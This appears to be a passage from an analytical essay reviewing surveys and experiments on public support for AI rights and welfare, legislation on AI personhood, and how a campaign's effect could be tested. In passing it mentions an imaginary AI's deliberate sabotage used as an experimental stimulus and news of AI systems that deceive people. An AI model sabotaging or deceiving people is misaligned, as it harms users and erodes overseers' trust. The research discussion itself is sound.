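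In the 2021 wave, 75 per cent agreed with the statement about respect. Fewer, 48 per cent, agreed with a statement somewhere in between, that sentient AIs "deserve to be included in the moral circle", meaning the set of beings whose interests count morally. The researchers didn't define "moral circle" for respondents and acknowledge that some may have misunderstood it. About a quarter agreed that the welfare of AIs was one of the most important social issues in the world. That is a much harder test, because people can support rights for a group without ranking its welfare that highly.

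Respondents in 2021 opposed torturing sentient AIs, but Pauketat and colleagues found little willingness to join a public demonstration against mistreatment. Respondents were more willing to have governments and companies fund research that protects sentient AIs.

The arrival of ChatGPT between the first two waves barely changed these views. Only nine of the 93 comparisons that Pauketat and colleagues made between 2021 and 2023 showed a statistically significant change, and the fall in support for respect, from 75 to 71 per cent, was not significant. People attributed more mind to existing AI systems, but mainly because they thought the systems were better at analytical thinking, which is an aspect of agency, not experience. They also felt more threatened by AI. If a product as widely publicised as ChatGPT hardly changed support for the rights of sentient AI, a petition with a few hundred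 signatures is unlikely to change it.

The headline percentages make support look somewhat broader than it is, because they count people who only "somewhat agree" and leave out everyone who answered "No opinion". In 2021 an average of 18 per cent chose "No opinion" on the group of questions that includes legal rights. If the share was the same in 2023, the 38 per cent who supported legal rights were about 31 per cent of everyone surveyed.

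Averages from the 2024 wave give a similar impression. The researchers combined related questions into scales from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. The average was close to neutral on both the scale for how people should treat sentient AIs (3.98), which includes respect, and the scale for protective policies and activism (3.81), which includes legal rights.

Some of the agreement may reflect acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with survey statements whatever they say. This is a particular risk in AIMS because respondents react to a long series of statements, many of them sympathetic to AI. Pauketat and colleagues acknowledge the problem but find some reassurance in the fact that most respondents also agreed that AIs should be subservient to humans. That is good reason to think people weren't just trying to sound kind, but it doesn't rule out acquiescence, since a person who agrees with everything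 would agree with both respect and subservience. The result for legal rights is more reassuring, because acquiescence would have led people to agree with that statement too, and most of those with an opinion rejected it.

### Which rights people would grant

Respondents to AIMS had to guess whether "legal rights" meant, for example, a law against torturing a robot or a robot's right to vote. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked about such rights separately. In May 2024 they surveyed 825 US adults and 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They defined "subjective experience" as having a point of view on the world, which includes perceiving things as well as feeling pleasure and pain. They asked respondents to suppose they were confident that an AI system had subjective experience. The table shows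 the percentage who somewhat or strongly agreed that such a system should have each protection, right or duty.

| An AI system with subjective experience should | Public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Have a responsibility to treat all other beings well | 85 | 81 |
| Be accountable for its actions | 77 | 74 |
| Receive care and protection, as pets do | 55 | 48 |
| Have "computing rights", such as energy and updates | 49 | 35 |
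| Be respected and treated the same as other people | 49 | 43 |
| Have legal protection from harm and mistreatment | 48 | 57 |
| Have some civil and political rights | 36 | 29 |
| Have the autonomy to act freely | 33 | 29 |

Nearly half of the public supported giving machines that can feel a legal right to protection from mistreatment, while 28 per cent opposed it. More people opposed than supported giving them civil and political rights, with 48 per cent against. If people accepted that a machine could feel, a campaign for an anti-cruelty law would start with more support than a campaign for citizenship.

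Respect for AI got much less support in Dreksler and colleagues' survey than in AIMS, probably because of the wording. They asked whether an AI system should be "respected and treated the same as other people", and someone could want people to be polite to robots without wanting robots treated as equals. They also offered a neutral answer, which AIMS does not.

The highest figures are for duties, with both groups far more willing to hold a machine with feelings responsible for its conduct than to protect it. Viewers of the parody videos similarly judged a robot's retaliation more harshly than a man's. This pattern is awkward for campaigners because people who regard a machine as a moral agent don't automatically regard it as a moral patient, and a story about what an AI system has done may leave them asking whom to blame.

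AI researchers seem more favourable than the public to legal protection, but after correcting for the number of comparisons, that gap is not statistically significant, while the gap on computing rights narrowly is. The researchers who answered may be unusual, since only 6.2 per cent of those who received the invitation took part, though the invitation said only that the topic was AI.

Older surveys found a similar pattern. Maartje de Graaf and colleagues surveyed 439 people and found them more willing to grant robots basic entitlements, such as access to energy and updates, than the right to vote or own property. The Robot Rights and Responsibilities scale is a questionnaire that covers both what robots owe and what people owe them. According to Dreksler and colleagues, work on this scale and de Graaf's line of research both found the same ordering, with the most support for duties and the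 least for political rights.

Legal personhood is the most demanding proposal, because a legal person can hold rights and duties in its own name. In a study published in 2021, Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter asked 1,061 US adults about it. Roughly a third would grant personhood to sentient AI in at least some cases, the lowest figure for any group in the survey, which also covered corporations, animals and people who haven't been born yet. More respondents would grant it to corporations, even though corporations can't feel anything and the question specified that the AI could. The law already treats corporations as persons, so respondents may have been endorsing a familiar arrangement rather than ranking moral importance.

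Dreksler and colleagues also asked whether society should protect the welfare of various groups "for their own sake". For AI with subjective experience, 43 per cent of the public agreed and 32 per cent disagreed. For animals, 91 per cent agreed, and for business corporations, 49 per cent did. It is hard to see what protecting a corporation for its own sake would mean, so some respondents probably paid little attention to that phrase.

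### Support for the systems that exist now

The same questions also covered AI without subjective experience, and support for protecting its welfare for its own sake was half as high, at 22 per cent. This is probably the closest these surveys come to measuring support for protecting today's AI, because most people doubt that present systems feel anything. When Dreksler and colleagues asked how likely it was that AI systems already had subjective experience, the median answer was 5 per cent from the public and 1 per cent from AI researchers.

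Even that 22 per cent is hard to interpret, because it is unclear what welfare could consist of for a system that has no experiences. Some of these respondents may hold something like the relational view of moral standing. Others may have been thinking of the system's owner, or agreeing out of habit.

Members of the public said that they would need to be 67 per cent confident (the median answer) that an AI system had subjective experience before granting it at least some moral consideration. On these figures, the typical respondent's confidence that machines can feel would have to rise from 5 per cent to 67 per cent before she granted ChatGPT any moral consideration, let alone a legal right.

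AIMS found more openness to the idea of AI sentience. In the 2024 wave, 17 per cent of US adults thought that some existing robots or AIs were sentient, 45 per cent thought that none were, and 38 per cent weren't sure. The undecided group could matter to campaigners who argue from uncertainty about sentience, but someone who answers "not sure" might think ChatGPT is quite likely to be sentient or might never have considered the question.

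These results suggest that beliefs about machines' minds limit campaigns at least as much as beliefs about law do. About half of the public already say they would protect a machine by law if they were confident it had experiences, so a campaign that convinced them of that could gain a good deal of support without arguing about rights. But the experiments with George and Atlas showed that kicking videos hardly raise robots' perceived capacity for pain. It is also easy to support protecting a hypothetical machine. If millions of people came to think that their chatbots could suffer, a law to protect the chatbots would have drawbacks, such as higher prices or restrictions on how people could use them, and support might shrink. Dreksler and colleagues caution that survey answers may not match what people would actually do or prioritize.

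### Two samples with different answers

Dreksler and colleagues recruited their public sample through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money. Many of the experiments on AI and moral concern also rely on Prolific. To test how well its samples represent the public, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, gave the AIMS questions to 1,099 adults from Ipsos and 1,510 from Prolific in November and December 2024. They used Prolific's "Representative Sample" option, which matches the US population on a few characteristics.

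| | Ipsos | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| Think that sentient AI already exists | 17% | 11% |
| Think that no existing AI is sentient | 45% | 64% |
| Support a ban on developing sentient AI | 66% | 57% |
| Have had a conversation with a robot or AI | 29% | 64% |
| Perceived mind of existing AI (0–100) | 45.6 | 40.6 |
| Treatment of sentient AI (1–7) | 3.98 | 3.79 |
| Protective policies and activism (1–7) | 3.81 | 3.58 |
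| Perceived threat from AI (1–7) | 4.72 | 4.47 |

The two samples differed significantly on 82 per cent of the questions, but with so many respondents, even a small difference can be statistically significant. The differences on the 7-point scales were only about a quarter of a point, though the gap in beliefs about existing AI was much larger. Prolific users also expressed less moral concern for particular kinds of AI, from cleaning robots to digital copies of human brains.

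Prolific users were more liberal, less religious and more familiar with AI. Researchers often try to correct for such differences by giving more weight to the kinds of people a sample lacks. That wouldn't work well here, because the characteristics that Pauketat and colleagues examined accounted for only about 4 per cent of the gap in moral concern. People with more exposure to AI tended to show more concern, yet Prolific users, who had more exposure, showed less concern than the other group.

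Ipsos may not represent the country perfectly either, because its respondents also join online panels, and people who do that may differ from people who never would. Its sample matches the census on more characteristics than Prolific's, including income, so it is probably the better guide to the country's views, but comparing the two can't show that the Ipsos answers are correct. Researchers still use Prolific partly because it costs less. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* estimated that Ipsos costs 40 to 50 per cent more and may take twice as long.

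The comparison casts more doubt on the average ratings in experiments than on the effects they find. If researchers show one group of Prolific users a robot being kicked and another group the same robot left alone, any difference between the groups still comes from the kick, because both consist of Prolific users. But either group's average concern may be lower than the country's, and so may Prolific users' average rating of a chatbot's mind.

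The size of an effect could also differ between populations. A message might have little effect on people who talk to chatbots every week and are already sure that the machines feel nothing, but sway people who have never thought about it. The opposite is also possible. Pauketat and colleagues warn that a message that persuades a Prolific sample might be less persuasive in the general population, because Prolific has unusually many vegetarians, vegans and non-religious people. A group that tested its petition on Prolific would benefit from repeating the test outside Prolific before spending money on the petition.

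Dreksler and colleagues found 48 per cent support for legal protection. Support might be a little higher in the country as a whole if Prolific users are less concerned about AI than other Americans.

### Wanting respect and a ban

Most Americans in the AIMS samples supported "a global ban on the development of sentience in robots/AIs". Support was 58 per cent in 2021, 62 per cent in 2023 and 66 per cent in 2024. By a rough calculation, the rise from 2021 to 2024 is too large to be chance. Support was higher in the 2023 supplement, at 69 per cent, but the question was worded differently. The supplement's questionnaire was also about the risks of AI, which may have made respondents think of dangers.

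In Dreksler and colleagues' public sample, 31 per cent agreed that governments should ban AI systems with subjective experience and 41 per cent disagreed. Their use of Prolific explains only part of the gap with AIMS, since 57 per cent of the Prolific users in AIMS supported a ban later that year. The answer options explain another part. AIMS offers no neutral option except "No opinion" and excludes those answers, whereas 21 per cent of Dreksler's respondents neither agreed nor disagreed. Excluding these respondents and those who answered "I don't know" raises support for a ban to 43 per cent, still well below the 57 per cent among Prolific users in AIMS.

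The rest may come from the wording. AIMS defines "sentience" in a way that brings suffering to mind, while "subjective experience" is more neutral. Whatever the reason, no single percentage is a reliable estimate of the share of Americans who want to ban sentient AI.

In 2023, 71 per cent favoured treating sentient AI with respect and 62 per cent favoured a ban on making it, so at least about a third must have favoured both. The two views are consistent, because how to treat a sentient AI that exists is a separate question from whether to make one. Somebody can oppose human cloning and still think that a cloned child would have the same rights as any other child.

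People could also support a ban for the AI's sake. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has called for a moratorium on research that might create artificial suffering, reasoning that the surest way to keep a machine from suffering is never to build one that can. His proposal partly inspired the AIMS questions about bans. Other supporters are afraid of AI. In the 2021 data, people who found AI more threatening were more cautious about developing it and more in favour of keeping it subservient. A yes to the ban doesn't show why a respondent supports it, so campaigners for AI rights can't count the 66 per cent as allies.

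Pauketat and colleagues suggested that fear of AI might reduce concern for it. Between 2021 and 2023, people felt significantly more threatened by AI, while support for protecting sentient AIs drifted down. The researchers worry that sentient AIs could end up like farmed animals today, whose sentience people acknowledge without giving them the legal protection they need.

There is little evidence for this trade-off. The fall in support was not statistically significant, and the comparison uses only two surveys. Moral concern for particular kinds of AI didn't fall. In 2021, people's caution about developing sentient AI was unrelated to how much moral consideration they thought it deserved, although more cautious people expected advocacy for AI to be less necessary in the future. Prolific users were less afraid of AI but also less concerned for it, which doesn't fit the trade-off either. In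 the experiments with Corion, the imaginary assistant, describing it as autonomous made AI seem more harmful and also raised support for treating AIs well.

A narrower version of the idea has better evidence, since Ezal's deliberate sabotage lowered people's moral concern for AIs in general. Perhaps people withdraw concern from machines that seem malicious, but not from those that merely seem powerful. If so, warnings that AI is advancing too fast would probably do little harm to campaigns for AI rights, but news of AI systems that deceive or attack people could do more.

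### What legislatures, courts and companies have done

Public opinion matters to AI rights partly because it might influence laws. So far the laws have mostly been against AI rights. Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would declare AI systems non-sentient and bar anyone from marrying one.

These laws seem more likely to be a reaction to environmental campaigns than to sympathy for robots. Campaigners in several countries have sought legal personhood for rivers and forests. Utah's list of things that can't be legal persons also includes plants, animals and bodies of water, and Idaho's includes "environmental elements". Legislators may have added AI because they were already writing a list.

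The European Parliament went furthest in the other direction when, in 2017, it asked the European Commission to consider whether the most sophisticated autonomous robots should eventually become "electronic persons", responsible for compensating people for the damage they cause. Press reports and critics often discussed this as a plan for robot rights. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) describes the intent as "expressly pragmatic": if an advanced system hurt somebody and no human was at fault, the victim could still claim compensation from a legal person. If a delivery robot broke a pedestrian's leg, for example, she could claim against the robot, perhaps through a compulsory insurance fund. This status would make the robot accountable, much as most of Dreksler's respondents wanted, but would not protect it from mistreatment. The idea was not adopted, and in 2020 the Parliament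 stated that AI systems have no legal personality.

*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* cites a 2021 survey of US court decisions that found little support among judges for expanding legal personhood. It distinguishes the fictional personhood that the law gives companies for practical reasons from the personhood of beings with fundamental rights that nobody may take away. It reports a growing consensus that the reasons for considering AI personhood support the second kind. Katherine Forrest, a judge writing in the *Yale Law Journal*, suggested that if an AI showed evidence of sentience, courts might have to consider giving it rights like those of humans or protections like those of animals. Public sympathy wouldn't be evidence of sentience, though it might make people more willing to look for it.

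Companies can act without a law. In August 2025 Anthropic gave some versions of Claude the ability to end a conversation with a persistently abusive user, as a last resort after attempts to redirect the user had failed. The user can start a new chat straight away. Anthropic presented the measure as part of its work on AI welfare. It said it was highly uncertain whether Claude had any moral status, but considered the measure a precaution with little downside. It also reported signs of apparent distress when it tested how the model responded to harmful requests.

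This protection is not quite an AI right, because it isn't a legal entitlement and Anthropic could withdraw it at any time. It also isn't an industry standard. Dreksler and colleagues quote Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, as calling research on AI welfare "premature, and frankly dangerous".

None of the public explanations for these measures mentions sympathy for mistreated machines. The state laws deny personhood, the European proposal was about compensation, and Anthropic cited its own uncertainty and tests. The petition that followed the "AI Torture Chamber" demanded a way for AI systems to end abusive conversations, but it appeared more than a year after Anthropic had introduced one. However, UFAIR already existed when Anthropic did so, and Anthropic's staff had presumably seen the same videos as everyone else, so public feeling may have had some unrecorded influence.

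In one case, a company did mention the public among its reasons. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights (the stored numbers that make up a model) of the models it had released, even after retiring them. UFAIR had complained about deletion for most of that year, but Anthropic's reasons included safety, research, the possible welfare of the models, and the loss to users who value a particular model. Those users seem similar to the people who protested over GPT-4o.

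## Whether messages and exposure change support for AI rights

Nobody seems to have published a study that surveys people before and after a campaign to see whether it changes their views on AI rights, though this would be the simplest test. Campaigns as small as UFAIR's would give researchers little to measure.

Experiments and surveys can partly fill the gap. Experiments can test whether reading or watching something changes people's answers about AI rights a few minutes later, and surveys can measure how many people have come across robot abuse. Together they give a rough idea of how large an effect a campaign might have and how hard it would be to notice.

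### Eleven rights and four short texts

*Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (Lima, Kim and colleagues, 2020) tested messages about rights on 1,270 Americans from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money. Participants rated a statement about each of 11 possible rights before and after reading a short text about legal rights. Ratings ranged from −2 ("strongly disagree") to 2 ("strongly agree"). The table shows the averages before and after the text.

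| Right | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Protection from cruel treatment and punishment | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Freedom of speech | −0.39 | −0.18 |
| Copyright | −0.39 | −0.25 |
| Privacy | −0.58 | −0.41 |
| Free choice of occupation | −0.74 | −0.54 |
| Payment for work | −0.80 | −0.51 |
| A nationality | −0.81 | −0.51 |
| Suing and being sued | −0.83 | −0.55 |
| Entering contracts | −0.86 | −0.57 |
| Life | −0.96 | −0.67 |
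| Holding assets | −0.98 | −0.66 |

On average, participants opposed every right except protection from cruelty, which they supported only mildly. People under 35 were less opposed than older people, and liberals and moderates were less opposed than conservatives. Whether the statements were about robots or AI programs made no significant difference.

Each participant read one of four texts, chosen at random. The effect sizes in the next table show the average change relative to how widely the answers varied. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

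| What the text told readers | Effect size |
|---|---|
| Some non-humans already have legal rights, such as companies and New Zealand's Whanganui River | 0.44 |
| An entity doesn't have to be human to be a legal person | 0.28 |
| Scholars disagree about what an entity needs in order to be a legal person | 0.14 |
| Not all humans have had the same rights, as with slaves, women and children | 0.13 |

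Concrete examples of non-humans with rights worked best, moving the average answer by 0.41 points on a scale spanning four points. The average answer did not move from opposition to support for any right. About 17 per cent of the participants who had been opposed overall were in favour overall afterwards.

Every participant read one of the texts, so nobody knows how much the answers would have changed if some people had read an unrelated text instead. Lima and colleagues think that seeing similar questions twice had little effect, because the answers moved in the same direction for every right. But participants who guessed that the researchers wanted more support would also have changed their answers in the same direction each time.

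Comparing the texts answers this worry better, because everyone saw the questions twice. The examples of non-humans moved people by 0.41 points, while the examples of humans moved them by only 0.13. The difference of 0.28 points is probably a fairer estimate of the best text's effect, though a text about a river with rights also hints more strongly at the answer the researchers want.

The experiment can't show whether any of the change lasted. Participants spent about a minute and a half on the text, answered the second set of questions straight away, and finished the whole survey in about six minutes. Lima and colleagues do not report surveying them again.

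The researchers suggest that real-life exposure could change views more, because their own texts were so short. But it could also change views less, because people who come across a petition online can stop reading whenever they like. Participants in the study had to spend at least four seconds on each of the six to nine cards that made up a text, and had to reread the text if they failed a question about it.

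Lima and colleagues repeated the study with 164 people who matched the US population on gender, age and region. This group ranked the rights in a similar order to the first group's, with a correlation of 0.86 before the text and 0.66 after it. The cards looked different in this version, so the researchers didn't compare how far views moved, and the second study doesn't confirm the size of the change.

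### Facts about the law and pity for a robot

A campaign with a video of someone smashing a robot tries to make viewers feel sorry for the robot. Lima's texts could instead change readers' minds about what the law can do. Someone who learns that a river is a legal person may decide that a robot could be one too, without pitying robots or thinking that they can feel.

The rights that gained the most support fit this explanation. After participants read the examples of non-humans, support rose by 0.60 points for suing and being sued, 0.58 for entering contracts and 0.55 for holding assets. Companies have all three rights, and the text included their ability to sue and make contracts. These rights can also help people whom a robot has injured.

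Support for protection from cruelty, the right that matters most to a campaign against robot abuse, hardly changed. Average support was 0.17 on a scale that goes up to 2, so it had plenty of room to rise, although Lima and colleagues suggest that existing support left little. A more likely reason for the small change is that the texts were about who can be a legal person and gave readers no new reason to object to cruelty. A video might raise support more, but this experiment gives no evidence that it would.

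Participants were also less favourable to protecting robots from cruelty when the statement said that robots should have a "right" to this protection. Before participants read a text, this difference had an effect size of at least 0.39, larger than the overall effects of three of the four texts. Lima and colleagues conclude that people think cruelty to machines is unacceptable but don't see a right as a reasonable way to prevent it. Campaigners could get more signatures by leaving out the word "right", but those signatures would be weaker evidence of support for AI rights.

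Campaigners against deleting AI have a harder task. A right to life was the second least popular of the 11 rights, and it was even less popular when the statement said that nobody should be able to turn off or kill a robot. UFAIR asks for something close to this, but nearly everyone is used to turning machines off.

### Who asks and who listens

*Attitudes, Prior Interaction, And Petitioner Credibility Predict Support For Considering The Rights Of Robots* (Spence, Edwards and Edwards, 2018) examined willingness to sign a petition presented by either a human or Pepper, the humanoid robot. According to Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024), 46 per cent of the 167 students who took part were willing to sign.

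Students' negative attitudes towards robots, their earlier interaction with robots, and how credible they found the petitioner helped predict whether they would sign. Whether the petitioner was a human or Pepper made no significant difference. UFAIR wrote its petition in the name of a chatbot, and this result is no evidence that doing so helps or hurts. But if about half of the students met each petitioner, the study would probably have missed any difference smaller than about 20 percentage points.

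The credibility result is weak evidence that campaigns should choose a spokesperson people trust, because participants rated the petitioner's credibility themselves. Someone who already likes the idea of robot rights may think better of anyone who proposes it. To test whether credibility itself increases support, researchers would have to introduce the same petitioner to some people as a respected engineer and to others as a hobbyist.

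The 46 per cent also isn't a measure of how many students supported AI rights. The petition was about considering the rights of robots, and a person can want a question considered without having an answer to it. Some students may have agreed just to be helpful. The study didn't measure students' views before the request, so it can't show that the petition changed them.

A campaign can persuade only people who pay attention to it. EASP's *Social Psychology in the Age of AI* (2026), a conference programme, summarises five studies, with 2,129 participants in total, of "substratism", which means caring less about AIs because they are made of silicon and wires instead of flesh and blood. People's substratism scores predicted whether they chose to learn about an AI rights charity and its petition. The preprint, *Substratism*, reports that the scores also predicted whether people put humans and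 animals before AIs when deciding on donations to charity.

People with a stronger bias against AIs are presumably less likely to read a campaign's petition, so the campaign will tend to reach people who already partly agree with it. A group that surveyed visitors to its website would find a lot of support for AI rights, even if the website had never changed anyone's mind.

### Imagining a machine's point of view

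Charities often ask people to imagine how a victim feels. Ladak, Wilks and Anthis (2023), in *Extending Perspective Taking to Non-Human Animals and Artificial Entities*, tested this approach on 273 Americans. Everyone read the same article about an imaginary "emulation", a software copy of a human brain working in a factory. The article described its unpleasant working conditions, the harm they did to its mind, and how its owners shut it down because it was obsolete. The researchers asked one group to imagine how the emulation felt, asked another to stay objective, and gave a third no instructions.

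| Average score (1–7) | Imagine its feelings | No instructions | Stay objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compassion and similar emotions | 4.16 | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Moral concern for emulations | 3.95 | 4.05 | 4.04 |

People who imagined the emulation's feelings felt more compassion than people who tried to stay objective, but they did not show more moral concern or less prejudice against artificial beings in general.

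Ladak and colleagues think two effects may have cancelled out. In their statistical model, imagining the emulation's feelings raised moral concern by increasing compassion and a sense of closeness, while staying objective raised it in some way they didn't measure. The part about compassion depends on a correlation between compassion and moral concern. Compassion may cause concern, or soft-hearted people may tend to score high on both.

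For a campaign, the group with no instructions is the right comparison, because people who see a petition aren't usually trying to stay detached. Compared with that group, imagining the emulation's feelings made little difference even to compassion. Ladak and colleagues cite a review of experiments with human victims, which found that imagining a victim's feelings seemed to increase empathy mostly because the comparison group had been told to stay objective and felt less empathy than usual. So a slogan such as "Imagine you're the robot" may add little to the effect of the robot's story.

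The story itself might still have made people care more about emulations, but the experiment couldn't test this because all three groups read it. Readers also found the story hard to believe, rating its believability 2.51 out of 5. The low believability probably doesn't explain the whole result, though, because the researchers ran the same experiment with an article about a farmed pig and again found no overall effect on moral attitudes.

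In *Influence of perspective taking through robotic virtual agents on prosocial behavior*, Hang, Ono and Yamada (2022) got a more encouraging result by showing people a robot's point of view instead of asking them to imagine it. Participants watched one robot help another, from the viewpoint of either the helper or the receiver. They then played the dictator game, in which one player decides how much to share with another. Those who had watched as the receiver were more generous to a robot than those who had watched as the helper. Their behaviour towards another human participant didn't change.

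A campaign could copy this by filming abuse through the robot's own camera. But the study compared two robots' viewpoints, so the helper's view may have made people less generous, rather than the other robot's view making them more generous. Sharing something in a game is also much easier than supporting a law.

### Messages with unexpected effects

Some messages about AI have changed views in ways campaigners wouldn't want. People who read about robots dying from hazardous work cared less about them. Describing an AI assistant as able to feel raised support for banning advanced AI in one experiment, though not in later ones.

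A message can also make people more willing to accept a policy without making them support it. The EASP programme describes experiments by Pierce Veitch, Scott Claessens and Jim Everett on the claim that countries are racing to develop AI. In two studies with 762 people, warnings about rival groups' AI made participants feel more threatened but didn't raise their explicit support for weaker regulation. In another study with 595 people, such warnings did make participants more likely to consent to repealing regulations, through milder attitudes such as tolerance and acceptance.

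A campaign against mistreating robots could reduce opposition to AI rights without increasing support. After watching a video, a person might still not support a law against cruelty to robots, but she might no longer mind if someone else proposed one. Laws often pass because few people object to them, so this would be a success for the campaign. A survey that measured only support would not detect the change.

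Videos of abuse also seem to affect which laws people think of. Yang and colleagues found that people who watched the abuse of a more humanlike robot moved from talking about property law towards proposing something like animal rights. Everyone in that study saw a robot being abused, so it can't show whether the abuse itself increased support for such rights. Küster and colleagues included unharmed robots in their viral video experiment, but they didn't ask participants about legal rights.

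More evidence may come soon. In January 2026, Pauketat said the Sentience Institute was studying the effects of AI narratives, but she gave no results.

### The people who have seen robot abuse

A campaign has to reach people as well as persuade them. In the 2024 wave of AIMS, Pauketat and colleagues found that 13 per cent of the representative sample had seen robot abuse in a GIF or other visual media, and 4 per cent had seen it in person. The Spot video had millions of views, but most Americans either don't remember seeing anything like it or didn't think of it as abuse.

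People with more exposure to AI in general tended to show more moral concern for it, but Pauketat and colleagues didn't report a separate correlation for having seen robot abuse. The institute publishes its data, so anyone could calculate one, but only about 143 people, or 13 per cent of the sample, had seen robot abuse. If 38 per cent of the others supported legal rights for sentient AI, a comparison of that size could reliably detect only a gap of about 12 points or more.

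Even a clear correlation wouldn't show that the clips had changed anyone's views. People who like robots watch more videos of them, and websites then recommend more of the same. *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences* reports that, in a survey of 300 people, being a science-fiction fan was among the strongest predictors of moral consideration for AIs. A *Star Trek* fan who has seen the Spot video might support AI rights because of *Star Trek* rather than the video.

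The question's wording creates another problem. Two people could both remember the video of an engineer kicking Spot, but only the one who saw cruelty rather than a balance test might tick the box for "robot abuse". Answers would then partly measure how people already judge the treatment of robots, and would correlate with moral concern even if the video had no effect.

Prolific users were more likely than the representative sample to have seen robot abuse in visual media (22 per cent had), yet they showed less moral concern for AI. The two groups differ in many other ways, so this comparison does not establish that seeing the abuse reduced Prolific users' concern.

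The 2021 wave has the same limits. Pauketat and colleagues found that exposure to stories and information about AI predicted five of their six measures of moral consideration, while owning a robotic device predicted none. They suggest that stories may shape opinion more than devices do, but acknowledge that the results are only correlations. Their exposure measure also appears to combine a question about reading and watching material on AI with one about interacting with AI devices, so it can't isolate the effect of stories, or of robot abuse clips in particular.

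### What a national survey would miss

Suppose, purely for illustration, that seeing a clip of robot abuse raises support for AI rights by 5 percentage points. If the clip affected only the 13 per cent who had seen one, national support would rise by 13 per cent of 5 points, or about 0.65 points.

A rise of 0.65 points is too small for an ordinary poll to detect. If support is around 38 per cent, chance alone can easily produce a difference of up to about 4 points between two surveys of 1,100 people each. A real change would have to be about 6 points for the surveys to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. To detect a 0.65-point rise equally reliably, each survey would need nearly 90,000 people.

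On the same assumption, four in five adults would have to see a clip for national support to rise by 4 points. If the audience stayed at 13 per cent of adults, the clip would have to raise viewers' support by about 31 points to produce the same national rise, which seems very unlikely for a short video.

Stable support in the AIMS surveys makes it unlikely that viral videos had a large effect on national opinion, unless something else pushed opinion the other way at the same time, though it doesn't prove that the videos have no effect. If a poll found a rise in support after a campaign, the cause might be something else that happened that month, such as a new chatbot or a frightening news story.

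### A trial that could test a campaign

A randomised trial would deal with both problems. Everyone in one group would watch the campaign's video, so people who had never seen it wouldn't dilute the effect. A control group would answer the same questions in the same week, so the news should affect both groups equally. If the video raised support from 38 to 43 per cent, a trial with about 1,500 people in each group would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

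A useful trial would have four groups:

1. The control group watches a robot doing a task.
2. Another group watches the same robot doing the same task while a person knocks it over.
3. Another group watches the person knock the robot over, and then a campaigner asks for a law to protect robots for their own sake.
4. The last group watches the control video, and then a campaigner argues for the same law on the grounds that nobody knows which machines can feel.

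Comparing the control group with group 2 would show the effect of the abuse footage alone. Comparing groups 2 and 3 would show whether the campaigner's request adds anything, which matters because most viral videos don't include one. Group 4 would test whether a campaign can work without footage of abuse. Comparing each of the other three groups with the control group increases the risk of a false positive, and a strict correction for this would raise the number of participants needed to about 2,000 per group.

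The questions should cover each of the five steps. Researchers could ask how sorry participants felt for the robot, whether they thought it could feel pain, and how much moral concern they had for that robot and for chatbots. They could then ask whether participants would support a law against abusing robots, whether they would mind if one passed, and whom it should protect. AIMS already has suitable questions about legal rights, supporting campaigns against the exploitation of sentient AIs, and joining a demonstration. At the end, researchers could let participants choose whether to read about an AI rights charity and sign its petition, to test whether they would act on their views.

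Lima and colleagues asked about rights just before and just after the message, which makes the purpose of the study obvious. The researchers should avoid this, perhaps by putting the first questions in a longer survey a few weeks earlier. They should also recruit participants from outside Prolific.

The most important addition would be a follow-up about a month later, preferably in a survey that also covered other subjects. Effects often fade, so the follow-up needs more people than the original test. If half of an assumed 5-point rise faded within a month, the trial would need about 6,000 people in each group to detect the remaining 2.5 points. Asking people how strongly they support a law, not just whether they do, would reduce that number. The researchers would also have to check who had dropped out, since people annoyed by the video might be less willing to answer again.

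Such a trial would still only measure the effect of watching the whole video, and many people who saw it online would scroll past. To include them, a campaign could send its advertisements to a random half of a list of people and later survey everyone on the list, including those who ignored the advertisements. If half of the recipients watched the video, the assumed 5-point effect would again shrink to 2.5 points, and the campaign would have to survey about 6,000 people in each half of the list.
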